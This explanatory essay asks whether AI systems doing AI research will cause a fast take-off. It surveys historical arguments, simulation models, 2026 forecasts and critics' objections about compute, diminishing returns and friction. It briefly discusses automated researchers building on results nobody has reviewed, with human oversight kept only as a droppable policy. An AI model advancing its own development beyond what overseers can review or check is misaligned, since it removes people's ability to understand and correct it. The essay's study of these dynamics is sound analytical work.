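# Does AI-Assisted Research Lead to a Fast Take-off? Productivity Gains, Compute and Other Bottlenecks

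## What a fast take-off is and what AI progress is made of

Companies that develop artificial intelligence now use their own AI systems to build the next ones. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Writing code is only part of building a model, so the next Claude does not arrive eight times sooner. Suppose a new model takes twelve months, with three spent writing code and nine spent on experiments, training runs and decisions. If coding becomes eight times faster, its three months shrink to about eleven days, and the model is ready after a little under nine and a half months.

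Gains of this kind might still build on one another. A *fast take-off* is a rise from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI within about a year or less, with AI itself doing the improving. In a *slow take-off*, AI may change the world just as much, but over a longer time, and weaker systems have large effects along the way. Some economic theory supports the fast version. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, from METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do, points to economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months.

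*Recursive self-improvement* is the loop in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. Anthropic reserves the phrase for a system that designs and develops its successor with no human help, and no such system exists yet. Under either definition, the loop could speed up or fade. A *software intelligence explosion* is a loop that speeds up through better algorithms and data alone. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) singles out this case because it would not have to wait for more chips to be manufactured.

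### Where the idea comes from

In his 1959 report *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the British statistician I. J. Good wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. His better-known version of the argument, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

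The weak point is the last step, because a machine may be able to design a better one without setting off an explosion if the gains shrink. Suppose intelligence can be measured, and a machine 10% more intelligent than its human makers designs a successor 5% better than itself, which designs one 2.5% better, and so on. Intelligence would then level off at a little over a fifth above the human level. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, centres on this problem. It quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who thought the argument depended on a "proportionality thesis", the claim that an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems one can then design.

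Yudkowsky had already argued the matter with the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008, in blog posts that later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He expected one AI to overtake everything else in weeks or hours, though he allowed that his argument would also hold for a rise over two years. His reason was that, throughout history, whatever made the improvements had been separate from what it improved. Evolution built the human brain and brains built science, but science has not rewritten the brain. He compared this to an investor who spends the interest on a bond every year and so gains the same amount each time (y = m·t). An AI that rewrites its own algorithms is like an investor who buys more bonds with the interest, so that growth depends on what has already accumulated and is exponential (dy/dt = m·y). Yudkowsky did not believe that equations this simple could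 describe a real AI, but he used them to explain why he did not expect past trends to continue.

Yudkowsky also knew of cases where self-improvement had stopped. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can work on its own code, but this speeds it up only once. EURISKO, a program that could revise its own problem-solving rules, improved some of them and then stalled. From such cases Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving system should either stop improving or improve explosively, since anything in between would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. He expected AI to improve explosively, and cited human evolution as evidence. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our body size, and evolution did not need more and more time for each step towards it.

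Hanson answered that tools have always helped to make better tools, but that this mutual improvement had permanently changed the growth rate of the world economy at most three times. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better computer tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience in San Francisco. A few years later Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. It had never become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson's explanation was that a good tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. The case shows that useful tools do not always lead to a take-off. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because Engelbart's tools left the thinking to people, while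 today's AI systems do part of it themselves.

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argued that before anyone builds the most powerful AI systems, someone will build slightly worse ones that already transform the world. He therefore expected a continuous acceleration spread across many actors, and thought a breakthrough inside one small group less likely. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, records his test, under which a take-off is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow take-off would involve far faster growth than the world economy has ever had. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom instead classifies take-offs by how long they last. A slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate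 one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. His moderate category therefore includes an eleven-month take-off, which most people living through it would consider fast.

Scott Alexander, of the blog Astral Codex Ten, made a similar complaint about the word when he reviewed a 2023 model by the researcher Tom Davidson. Davidson's forecast counted as "slow", although it has AI going from being able to do 20% of jobs to all of them in about three years, and becoming significantly superhuman within a year after that. Alexander compared this to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual from one millimetre to the next but still too steep to ski.

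### How a company makes a frontier model

Yudkowsky pictured a program that edits its own code. Today's models improve less directly, when a company trains a successor, so any self-improvement loop depends on everything that training requires.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Developers start building one with *pretraining*, in which a network with billions of adjustable numbers predicts an enormous body of text piece by piece. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right continuation more likely. Pretraining takes weeks or months on thousands of chips. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge and can imitate almost any kind of writing, but it does not reliably do what a user asks.

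In the next stage, *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that led to high scores. Companies first used scores based on people's preferences, which turned models that imitated internet text into helpful assistants. They now also use the method on mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check the answer, which teaches models to reason at length before they reply.

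Researchers try out their ideas in small *trial experiments* long before the full-scale run. To test a new network design or mix of data, a team trains small models with and without the change. The team then has to judge whether the gain will hold in a model many times larger, and it may not. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that a group of Claude agents had worked on how a weak model could supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap in the test, compared with about 23% for two human researchers in a week, but the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

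Alongside this work, staff prepare *data* and carry out *evaluation*. They collect and filter data, write tasks for reinforcement learning, and have older models generate material for newer ones. They evaluate each model with safety tests and benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. Staff use the results to decide which experiments count as successes, so an error in evaluation can misdirect months of later work.

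AI progress draws on five inputs. The first is researchers' thinking, which goes into choosing experiments and interpreting the results. The next three are kinds of compute. *Training compute* goes into the models that a company releases or uses, *experiment compute* goes into trial runs, and AI assistants need compute of their own to run. The fifth input is data. Training, experiments and assistants can largely use the same chips, so a company that gives more of them to its assistants has fewer left for experiments unless it buys more. A coding assistant adds to the thinking but not to the supply of chips, although it may find ways to run each experiment with less compute.

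Forethought sorts the results of all this work into two sources of progress. The first is more compute, usually with more data. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was essentially a scaled-up GPT-2. The second is better software. Its most measurable part is *algorithmic progress*, meaning improvements in methods and data that give the same capability for less compute. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44. For language models, Forethought cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training efficiency doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. These figures probably understate software's contribution, because they measure only the drop in compute needed for existing abilities, and Forethought judges that new abilities have done much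 more to make AI useful.

### Uplift, research speed-up and pace of progress

Someone who says that AI has made research "twice as fast" may be talking about a person, a company or the models themselves.

*Uplift* is how many times more productive a person is at their own work with AI than without it. Productivity here can mean the speed of the work or its value, and METR (2026) asked about these separately in a survey, with one question on speed and three on value. The answers can differ widely. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of errors in Anthropic's software, and the engineer in charge estimated that a human would have needed four years for them. But Anthropic had put the work off for a long time and would hardly have spent four years of an engineer's time on it. The fixes were presumably worth less to the company than four years spent on whatever the engineer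 would otherwise have chosen.

*Research speed-up* is how many times faster an organisation's research as a whole advances with AI than without it. It tends to be smaller than uplift, because experiments are still limited by the supply of chips, and because a process goes no faster than its slow steps allow, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Anthropic ran into this limit when Claude began to write so much code that human review became the new bottleneck. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that if AI makes each researcher 2.83 times as productive and the company's compute stays the same, its research moves only about 1.77 times as fast. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

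In March 2026 the median respondent in a poll of Anthropic's research staff reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it, a figure Anthropic considers somewhat too high. In April the company stated that AI was still "well short" of doubling its overall pace of progress. If the poll figure is discounted, the two statements can both be true, because the poll asked about individual output and the April statement was about the company as a whole.

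The *pace of progress* is how fast the capabilities of new models rise per year from all causes, of which AI assistance is only one. Kwa estimates that compute triples every year, which would improve models even if every researcher worked without AI. New methods matter too. Epoch AI found that capabilities began rising faster around the time companies started using much more reinforcement learning and giving models more computation to reason with. People could have made both changes without AI's help, so a faster pace is weak evidence that AI is speeding up research. A steady pace does not rule out such a speed-up either, because AI may be making up for ideas that have become harder to find or for a slower supply of chips.

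### When a speed-up becomes a take-off

If AI doubles the speed of research and the factor stays at two, progress that used to take ten years takes five, and the next ten years' worth takes another five. This is a large and lasting gain, but research doesn't keep getting faster. If the factor instead starts at two and doubles after every two years' worth of progress, the first two years' worth takes one year, the next takes six months, and the next three months. All ten years' worth then takes just under two years. The initial speed-up is twofold in both cases.

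A steady tenfold speed-up would also fit ten years of progress into one. But a company whose speed-up is still below two can reach ten only if the speed-up keeps growing for long enough, and that growth is what makes it a take-off.

Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. If k is 0.9, each neutron from outside leads to ten in all before the chain dies out. This multiplication is strong but limited, and as the team drew out the control rod step by step, the neutron count rose and levelled off each time. At k = 1.0006, the count instead doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down. A small share of the neutrons arrive late, and without that delay the same k would have doubled the count every tenth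 of a second.

Yudkowsky did not mean this as an argument by analogy, but the two quantities have clear counterparts in AI research. One is how much further progress each gain causes by making AI a better researcher, which determines whether the speed-up grows. The other is the delay before a gain feeds back into research, which determines how quickly any growth could happen. This delay currently includes months of experiments and training.

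Those who expect a fast take-off think that once AI can do nearly all of the research, better software will keep the speed-up growing even with a fixed stock of chips. Others agree that AI makes research much faster, but expect limited compute and harder problems to prevent the speed-up from reinforcing itself. Still others think that factories, institutions and the slow adoption of technology will determine the pace of change, however fast the research goes.

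## The case that AI-assisted research leads to a fast take-off

People who expect a fast take-off disagree about dates, but most of them rely on the same argument:

1. AI will soon be able to do all the work of AI researchers.
2. A company can make many copies of such an AI and run each one faster than a person thinks, so its research labour multiplies.
3. This labour finds better algorithms, which make each copy smarter and cheaper to run.
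4. Better algorithms work on the chips that the company already has, so the loop needs no new hardware.
5. Progress therefore accelerates until software comes close to the limits of what those chips can do.

Those who forecast full automation start from how much work companies already hand over to AI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) cites figures from OpenAI and Anthropic in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. The tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used AI most went from about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic estimates that Claude led more than 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The spending suggests that researchers find the agents worth using, but it doesn't show how much the agents improve the next models. Claude's share of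 the work could also rise more slowly later if the hardest work is automated last.

The claim that AI researchers can be copied is less controversial. A human researcher takes decades to educate, while another copy of a model needs only chips to run on. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated that a leading company in 2027 could use 5% of its compute to run about 200,000 copies of an automated researcher, which they treated as equal to 50,000 workers who each finish tasks 30 times as fast as the best humans. Patel's estimate of speed, quoted on the economics blog Noahpinion, is lower, with AI already working about ten times as fast as humans. Since AI also works through nights and weekends, each automated researcher would do roughly 50 times as much in a week as a person.

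AI systems that do research can benefit from their own discoveries. If a new algorithm halves the computation that each copy of a system needs, the same chips can run twice as many copies. An algorithm that makes training more efficient can make the next model smarter. Kokotajlo and Lifland focus on software because a company can use a new algorithm almost immediately.

Even so, progress might not accelerate, because each improvement could be harder to find than the last. The loop speeds up only if r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once, is greater than 1. It must also end eventually, since expert-level thinking requires some minimum amount of computing power even with the best possible algorithm.

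### Simulating the loop

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, Forethought, 2025) simulates what happens after AI research is fully automated. The simulation starts when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, so that research labour grows 900-fold. From then on, the company's compute stays constant and only software improves. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently supplied half of all AI progress and compute the other half, and that nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe or to understand the results.

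The simulation moves forward one doubling of software at a time. A doubling is any improvement as useful as being able to run twice as many copies, and Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months. If full automation makes software progress eight times as fast, the first doubling takes about 11 days. After that, the time changes at every step:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

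Here p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of parallel researchers doubles. It is well below 1, because extra researchers get in each other's way and share the same chips. With the median inputs, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before. But r falls a little at every step and reaches zero at the limits of software, so a run that accelerates at first eventually slows down.

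| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Gain from parallel labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up is far smaller than 900-fold because experiments still need chips. Part of the evidence for its size comes from Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), for which five researchers from leading AI companies considered the same 900-fold increase in labour. They expected overall progress to become 2 to 20 times as fast, with an average of about 5, which Davidson and Houlden convert to 10 for software alone. When the same researchers estimated each source of the speed-up separately, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the combined figure was almost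 three times as high. A simple economic formula gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose 8 for the initial speed-up, partly because earlier AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements.

The distance to the limits is even less certain. Davidson and Houlden suppose that the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 computing operations to train, against perhaps 10^24 for everything a person learns in a lifetime. Closing that gap would make training 10,000 times as efficient. They then estimate how far an AI could improve on the brain, which has about 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in thirty years, far fewer than a brain that size could use. In total, they allow for between 6 and 16 successive tenfold gains in efficiency. The largest gain they found in past data was a hundredfold over three years, for GPT-2.

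They ran the simulation many times with random values from these ranges. In 57% of the runs, at least three years of AI progress happened within one year, and in 18% at least ten years did. For progress within four months, the shares were 41% and 12%. Three years is about the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, and in the simulation such a jump starts from systems that already match top experts in AI research. The 57% is therefore a rough estimate of the probability of a fast take-off once AI does all the research and nobody slows it down.

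The feedback loop has little effect on the odds of the one-year results, which would be almost the same if research jumped to its new speed and stayed there. With compute fixed, making three years of overall progress in one year requires software to improve at six times its recent speed. On the logarithmic scale that Davidson and Houlden use, about 60% of the range for the initial speed-up is already above six. Making ten years of progress requires twenty times the recent speed, and about 17% of the range is above that. The loop matters more over four months. Making three years of progress in that time requires eighteen times the recent speed. Only about a fifth of the runs start that fast, but twice as many reach that speed.

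Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. It does not describe how an AI would improve software, and it assumes smooth progress, with no new paradigm or sudden dead end. Holding compute constant is conservative, since companies would probably keep buying chips. The estimates could also be too high, because weaker AI systems may already have used up more of the easy improvements than the inputs assume. To test this, they simulated a gradual approach to full automation, and the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to 32%, probably because this version starts further from the limits and with a higher r. They conclude that progress could easily be three times as fast for a year and might be ten times as fast, but not thirty times without a major change in how AI works.

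### From milestones to speed multipliers

The simulation starts with AI that can already do all the research. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, also covers how AI gets to that point. In it, AI takes over research at a leading company during 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, said in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that this was faster than the team really expected, and suggested reading it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

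In the forecast behind the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the take-off into stages. They estimate how long people would need for each stage without AI help or extra compute. They then estimate a multiplier, which is how many times faster software improves with AI than without it.

| Milestone | Multiplier | Time to the next milestone, people only | Time to the next milestone, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
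| Superhuman coder: as good as the best human coder, but faster and cheap to copy | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | about 4 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher: the same for all AI research | 25 | 19 years | about 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human researcher | 250 | 95 years | about 2 months |
| Superintelligence: vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 | – | – |

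A constant multiplier of 25 would shrink the 19 years to nine months, and one of 250 would shrink them to four weeks. In the simulation, the multiplier rises from 25 to 250, and the 19 years shrink to about four months.

The estimate of 19 years already accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that an AI equal to the company's median researcher takes ten years' worth of human research, and that an AI equal to its best researcher takes another five, so total effort grows by half. The next gap in ability is twice as large, so effort has to grow by half twice more, from 15 years to about 34, a difference of 19 years. Small changes in such assumptions greatly change the estimate for the last stage, for which their 80% interval runs from 2.4 years to a million.

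The multipliers depend just as heavily on judgement. A superhuman coder would write code about 100 times as fast, but Kokotajlo and Lifland expect research to go only five times as fast, because teams would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. Most of the gain would come from using chips better. With code ready almost at once, a company could concentrate its compute on its most valuable project, run smaller experiments, and catch bugs before they ruin a result. The same method gave a multiplier of 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought was too high. They chose 25 instead, based on small informal surveys, one of which asked eight current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there.

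The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) presents a new model that separates coding from *research taste*, the ability to choose research directions and experiments and to learn from the results. In the first stage, the model projects the growth of AI's time horizon (the length of task that AI can complete) until AI can replace a company's entire coding staff. In the second, AI's research taste improves until it matches the best human researcher's. In the third, AI improves itself without human help. Each stage draws on a limited supply of compute for experiments.

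Once AI does all the coding, more coding adds little because the company cannot run many more experiments. Better taste still helps because it gets more out of each experiment. The fastest take-offs in the model usually occur when taste alone can keep the loop accelerating, which requires taste to improve faster than ideas get harder to find. In AI 2027, each doubling of the multiplier took about 30% less time than the one before. In the new model, with median inputs and improvements in taste alone, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. The doublings speed up in only 38% of the simulations.

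Lifland's version of the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow full coding automation within a year. He raised this to 30%, and raised the chance of it happening within three years from 43% to 60%. The model leaves out the automation of chip design and manufacturing, and companies with plentiful AI labour could also turn to research that needs less compute. Even so, at the end of 2025 one of AI 2027's main authors thought a take-off in under a year was unlikely.

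### The forecasts of November 2026

The same forecasters moved to earlier dates during 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median date for full coding automation had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, because coding agents had improved faster than expected. One weakness of their model was that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to full automation. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added forecasts in August based on how much AI speeds up software engineers and on AI companies' revenue, but the forecasters' dates hardly changed.

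The larger shift came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. All of them now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually every task before 2028. The second forecast is more relevant to take-off speed, because the two milestones would be less than a year apart if both arrive in 2027.

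They reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent growth in research taste puts the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated puts it in late 2027. Engineers' estimates of how much AI increases their productivity point to mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from rerunning the older model and keeping only the simulations in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026.

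The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because most of these methods rely on data from one company. The February date also comes from a model that had given such a low probability to the present that it may be wrong in ways that affect its forecasts too. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but could not reach a strong conclusion.

### Patel's comparison with mathematics

Early in 2026 Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030, and thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or even months. He changed his mind largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve high-school competition problems. In 2025 AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI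 system took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize.

Patel argues that a model can practise on thousands of mathematics problems and learn from every attempt because a computer can check its answers. He thinks AI research can be checked in a similar way, since a company can measure whether a new method makes training cheaper or models smarter.

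He also responds to the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues that AI can prove theorems but has shown little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Mathematicians care about this limitation because they want to understand their subject, so they value an idea like group theory more than a long list of solved problems. An AI company wants a method that works, whether or not anyone understands why. The persistent problem-solving at which AI already excels could therefore be worth more in AI research than in mathematics.

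Patel's example is the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it in 2015, two years before they did. Many researchers already knew that attention, its central technique, could pass information across long texts. An AI that knows the whole literature and never tires might find such combinations sooner. But this example relies on hindsight, because researchers at the time also knew many other ideas and had to run experiments to learn which ones worked together.

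The same difficulty weakens the comparison with mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof quickly and conclusively, but testing a training method requires a training run, and the result may not carry over cleanly to a larger model, as with the Claude agents' method in April. AI research might still resemble mathematics where tests are quick and need little compute, such as in making existing code run faster, but less so where only a full-scale run can settle the question.

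In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel repeats his long-held view that today's models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive because of it. But he argues that AI can master AI research before it overcomes such weaknesses, and that the automated researchers can then overcome them. For example, they could build tens of thousands of times more training environments than companies have now, so that models could practise other kinds of work. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, sees support for this in METR's finding. AI systems that cannot yet run a medium-sized internet business by themselves are already speeding up AI research, which suggests that the research does not require all-round competence.

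### No clear bottleneck

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, draws a similar conclusion from METR's report. He thinks that AI already makes progress about twice as fast, that no clear bottleneck prevents further acceleration, and that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR's researchers had looked for limits on algorithms, compute and data that would prevent further progress within twelve months, and found no evidence of significant ones. They were not confident in this finding, because their view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as they received more information. Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so Mowshowitz could not check it.

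Mowshowitz's own forecast is more cautious than his extrapolation. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in that year as the baseline. Lifland's median date for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 after the report, but Mowshowitz thinks the companies' own statements should have persuaded forecasters months earlier.

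The people who make these forecasts are few and know each other well, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that many of their premises remain hotly contested. They disagree with some of their critics less than the tone of the argument suggests. In a discussion hosted by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion that takes AI past every human expert before 2029 at over 50%. Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, put it at about 20%.

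### Where critics attack the argument

Ramez Naam, whose case Noahpinion summarises, doubts that full automation is close, because AI can still do only short pieces of the research process. People also disagree about how much of a researcher's saved time reaches the finished model, and about whether the measurements of 2026 show AI speeding up research or something else. Both disputes bear on whether full automation is close. The predicted dates for it come largely from extending recent trends, so the record of past technology forecasts is also relevant.

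Other critics accept that AI may do all the research but deny that the loop can continue without new hardware. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes their objection that, if thinking cannot replace experiments, a fixed stock of chips will eventually limit progress, however many automated researchers there are. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas instead question whether the acceleration would sustain itself. They estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, in which case AI could make research much faster without causing runaway progress.

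The last objection is that the five premises leave out adoption. Even if software improves as quickly as Davidson and Houlden think possible, factories, laboratories and institutions may take years to put it to use.

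## The case that AI speeds up research without a runaway

AI can do a growing share of the work of building its successors without progress continually accelerating. If each improvement takes more resources than the last, the extra research may only maintain the old pace or raise it once. The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert, the futurist Ramez Naam and Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI, all argued for this in 2026. None of them dismisses AI. Lambert expects "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" within a few years, but not a fast take-off.

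### Lossy self-improvement

In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects in March, Lambert describes three conditions he thinks a runaway requires. Models must be able to keep producing better models in a closed loop, each generation must bring a larger improvement than the last, and the process must not lose efficiency, because friction would make progress level off early. Lambert expects friction to undermine all three assumptions. He calls the result *lossy self-improvement*, in which models become central to building models, but a larger share of the effort goes into repetition and waste as a company puts more agents and compute into a problem.

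His general reason is the *complexity brake*, which he takes from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. Allen argued that the closer science comes to understanding intelligence, the harder each further step becomes. As evidence, the passage Lambert quotes cites the number of patents per thousand people, which peaked between 1850 and 1900 and has declined since. Patents are a rough measure of invention, since a minor invention counts as much as a major one. A bigger problem is that AI systems that do research might become more intelligent as they make discoveries, which nineteenth-century inventors did not. Research could then accelerate even though the problems get harder.

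Lambert's more specific reasons come from *post-training*, the work that turns a pretrained model into a useful product. He thinks the research AI can automate is too narrow. In Autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, agents run experiments to lower a model's test loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Agents do well at this because they have a single number to lower, but people do not always find a model with a lower loss more useful. In post-training, a team has to improve many abilities at once. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, which the team must gain without making the model worse at other tasks. He therefore expects scores on PostTrainBench, a benchmark of how well AI does post-training, to become misleading quickly.

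He saw a similar promise fail with AutoML, a field that used automated search to find better network designs and settings. It generated great excitement during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, but never changed his job. AutoML is a weak precedent, though, because its programs mostly searched among options that people had laid out, while today's agents can read papers, write new code and interpret results. Narrow research can also matter a great deal if it removes a bottleneck for other research. Training that needs less compute, for example, frees chips for other experiments.

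Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, expects people to keep deciding which projects get the remaining chips. Agents have so far worked mostly on local improvements that cost less than $1 million a day, and he doubts that a company would let them run experiments that cost billions from start to finish. Companies may also be unable to keep giving the same share of their growing compute to research, he argues, especially once they plan to go public. He considers this friction minor but permanent. It could end, however, if AI becomes better than people at choosing experiments, because companies that kept overruling it would fall behind those that didn't.

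Even if all these frictions are real, the loop can still accelerate progress. Suppose the first step of progress takes a year and, without friction, each step makes the next 50% faster. Ten steps would then take just under three years. If friction wastes four-fifths of each gain, each step makes the next only 10% faster, and ten steps take almost seven years, compared with ten years if progress didn't accelerate at all.

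Lambert's forecast holds only if the losses grow. If each gain in speed is half the one before, the speed levels off, as intelligence did in the example of machines that design their successors, and progress is then steady. His examples show that losses exist, but not that they grow this quickly. Forethought argues from past data that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

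"Runaway" can also mean growth that heads for infinity at a fixed date, which is more than a fast take-off needs. The example with 10% gains is a runaway of this kind, because its steps eventually take almost no time and any number of them would fit into eleven years. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that this can happen only if the time for one trip round the loop rapidly approaches zero. It cannot happen if training a new model always takes at least a few weeks. But Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential and has no such date. Suppose a new generation arrives every six months, and the first doubles the efficiency of software, the next multiplies it by four and the next by eight. Software is then 64 times as efficient after eighteen months.

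### What steady progress would look like

Lambert expects that, in hindsight, the trend will look more linear than exponential. AI is automating engineering now, which lets companies run more experiments and waste less chip time. It will then take over basic research, such as choosing settings and comparing network designs. He sees no simple way from there to AI that invents a new paradigm, as people did when they had models reason at length before answering. In his view, the bottom of every S-curve feels like the start of an exponential, as GPT-4 did in 2023 and the reasoning models did after it.

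Linear progress on a capability index can still mean very fast change. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, and Naam cites a rule of thumb that five more points correspond to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, the length of tasks a model can complete. If a company's models gained five points every four months, their scores would rise in a straight line, but the tasks they could complete would become about eight times as long every year. Lambert's forecast is hard to test because he does not specify a scale.

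*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Ball's early 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional, contains figures that show how progress can stay steady even as each step requires more compute. As a rough rule, ten times as much compute takes a model from 90% to 99% reliability, and another tenfold increase takes it to 99.9%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that when people do the research, better methods make a company's compute about four times as effective each year. At that rate, better methods provide a tenfold gain every twenty months. If AI doubled the speed of this research, each tenfold gain would take ten months. Reliability would then improve twice as fast, but still at a steady pace.

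By September, Lambert saw human understanding as the main bottleneck. He accepts that people may soon design and run experiments ten times as fast. But much of science consists of forming hypotheses, building intuition and communicating with colleagues, and he thinks AI will speed these up only slightly.

Three researchers whom Patel interviewed disagreed about how long such limits will last. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, expected AI researchers to become ten times as productive in about two years, and Beren Millidge found this plausible. Charlie O'Neill expected it to take five to ten years, because researchers need time to absorb information and decide which experiment to run next. Schulman also expected AI to surpass top experts at all computer-based work in three to four years, so even his forecast puts at least a year between the two milestones.

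Human understanding limits the pace of research only while people have to understand a result before anyone builds on it. Automated researchers could build on results that nobody at the company has had time to read. Managers might forbid this for safety reasons or to know what they are paying for, but that limit would be a policy the company could drop under pressure.

Lambert's position is close to that of the AI researcher Richard Ngo, whom he quotes. Ngo expects no superintelligence within the next eight years unless something changes, but he thinks things will move so fast that people with shorter forecasts will seem to have been right.

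### Naam's five types

Naam sorts what people call "recursive self-improvement" into five types. Type 1 is AI that makes human researchers more productive. In Types 2 to 4, AI works with increasing autonomy but still faces diminishing returns. Type 5 is a runaway loop that leads to superintelligence. In September, Naam saw real progress on Type 1 and on Type 2, in which powerful models train and improve smaller ones. He saw no clear evidence of Type 3, although the Chinese company Alibaba had just made strong claims, and certainly none of Type 4.

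Naam expects AI to improve itself autonomously eventually, but he doubts that this would produce a runaway without a major conceptual breakthrough. He estimates that the self-improvement loop is still five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. He also thinks autonomy is not close, because OpenAI's models reliably complete only research tasks that take a person about 15 minutes. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be underestimating it too.

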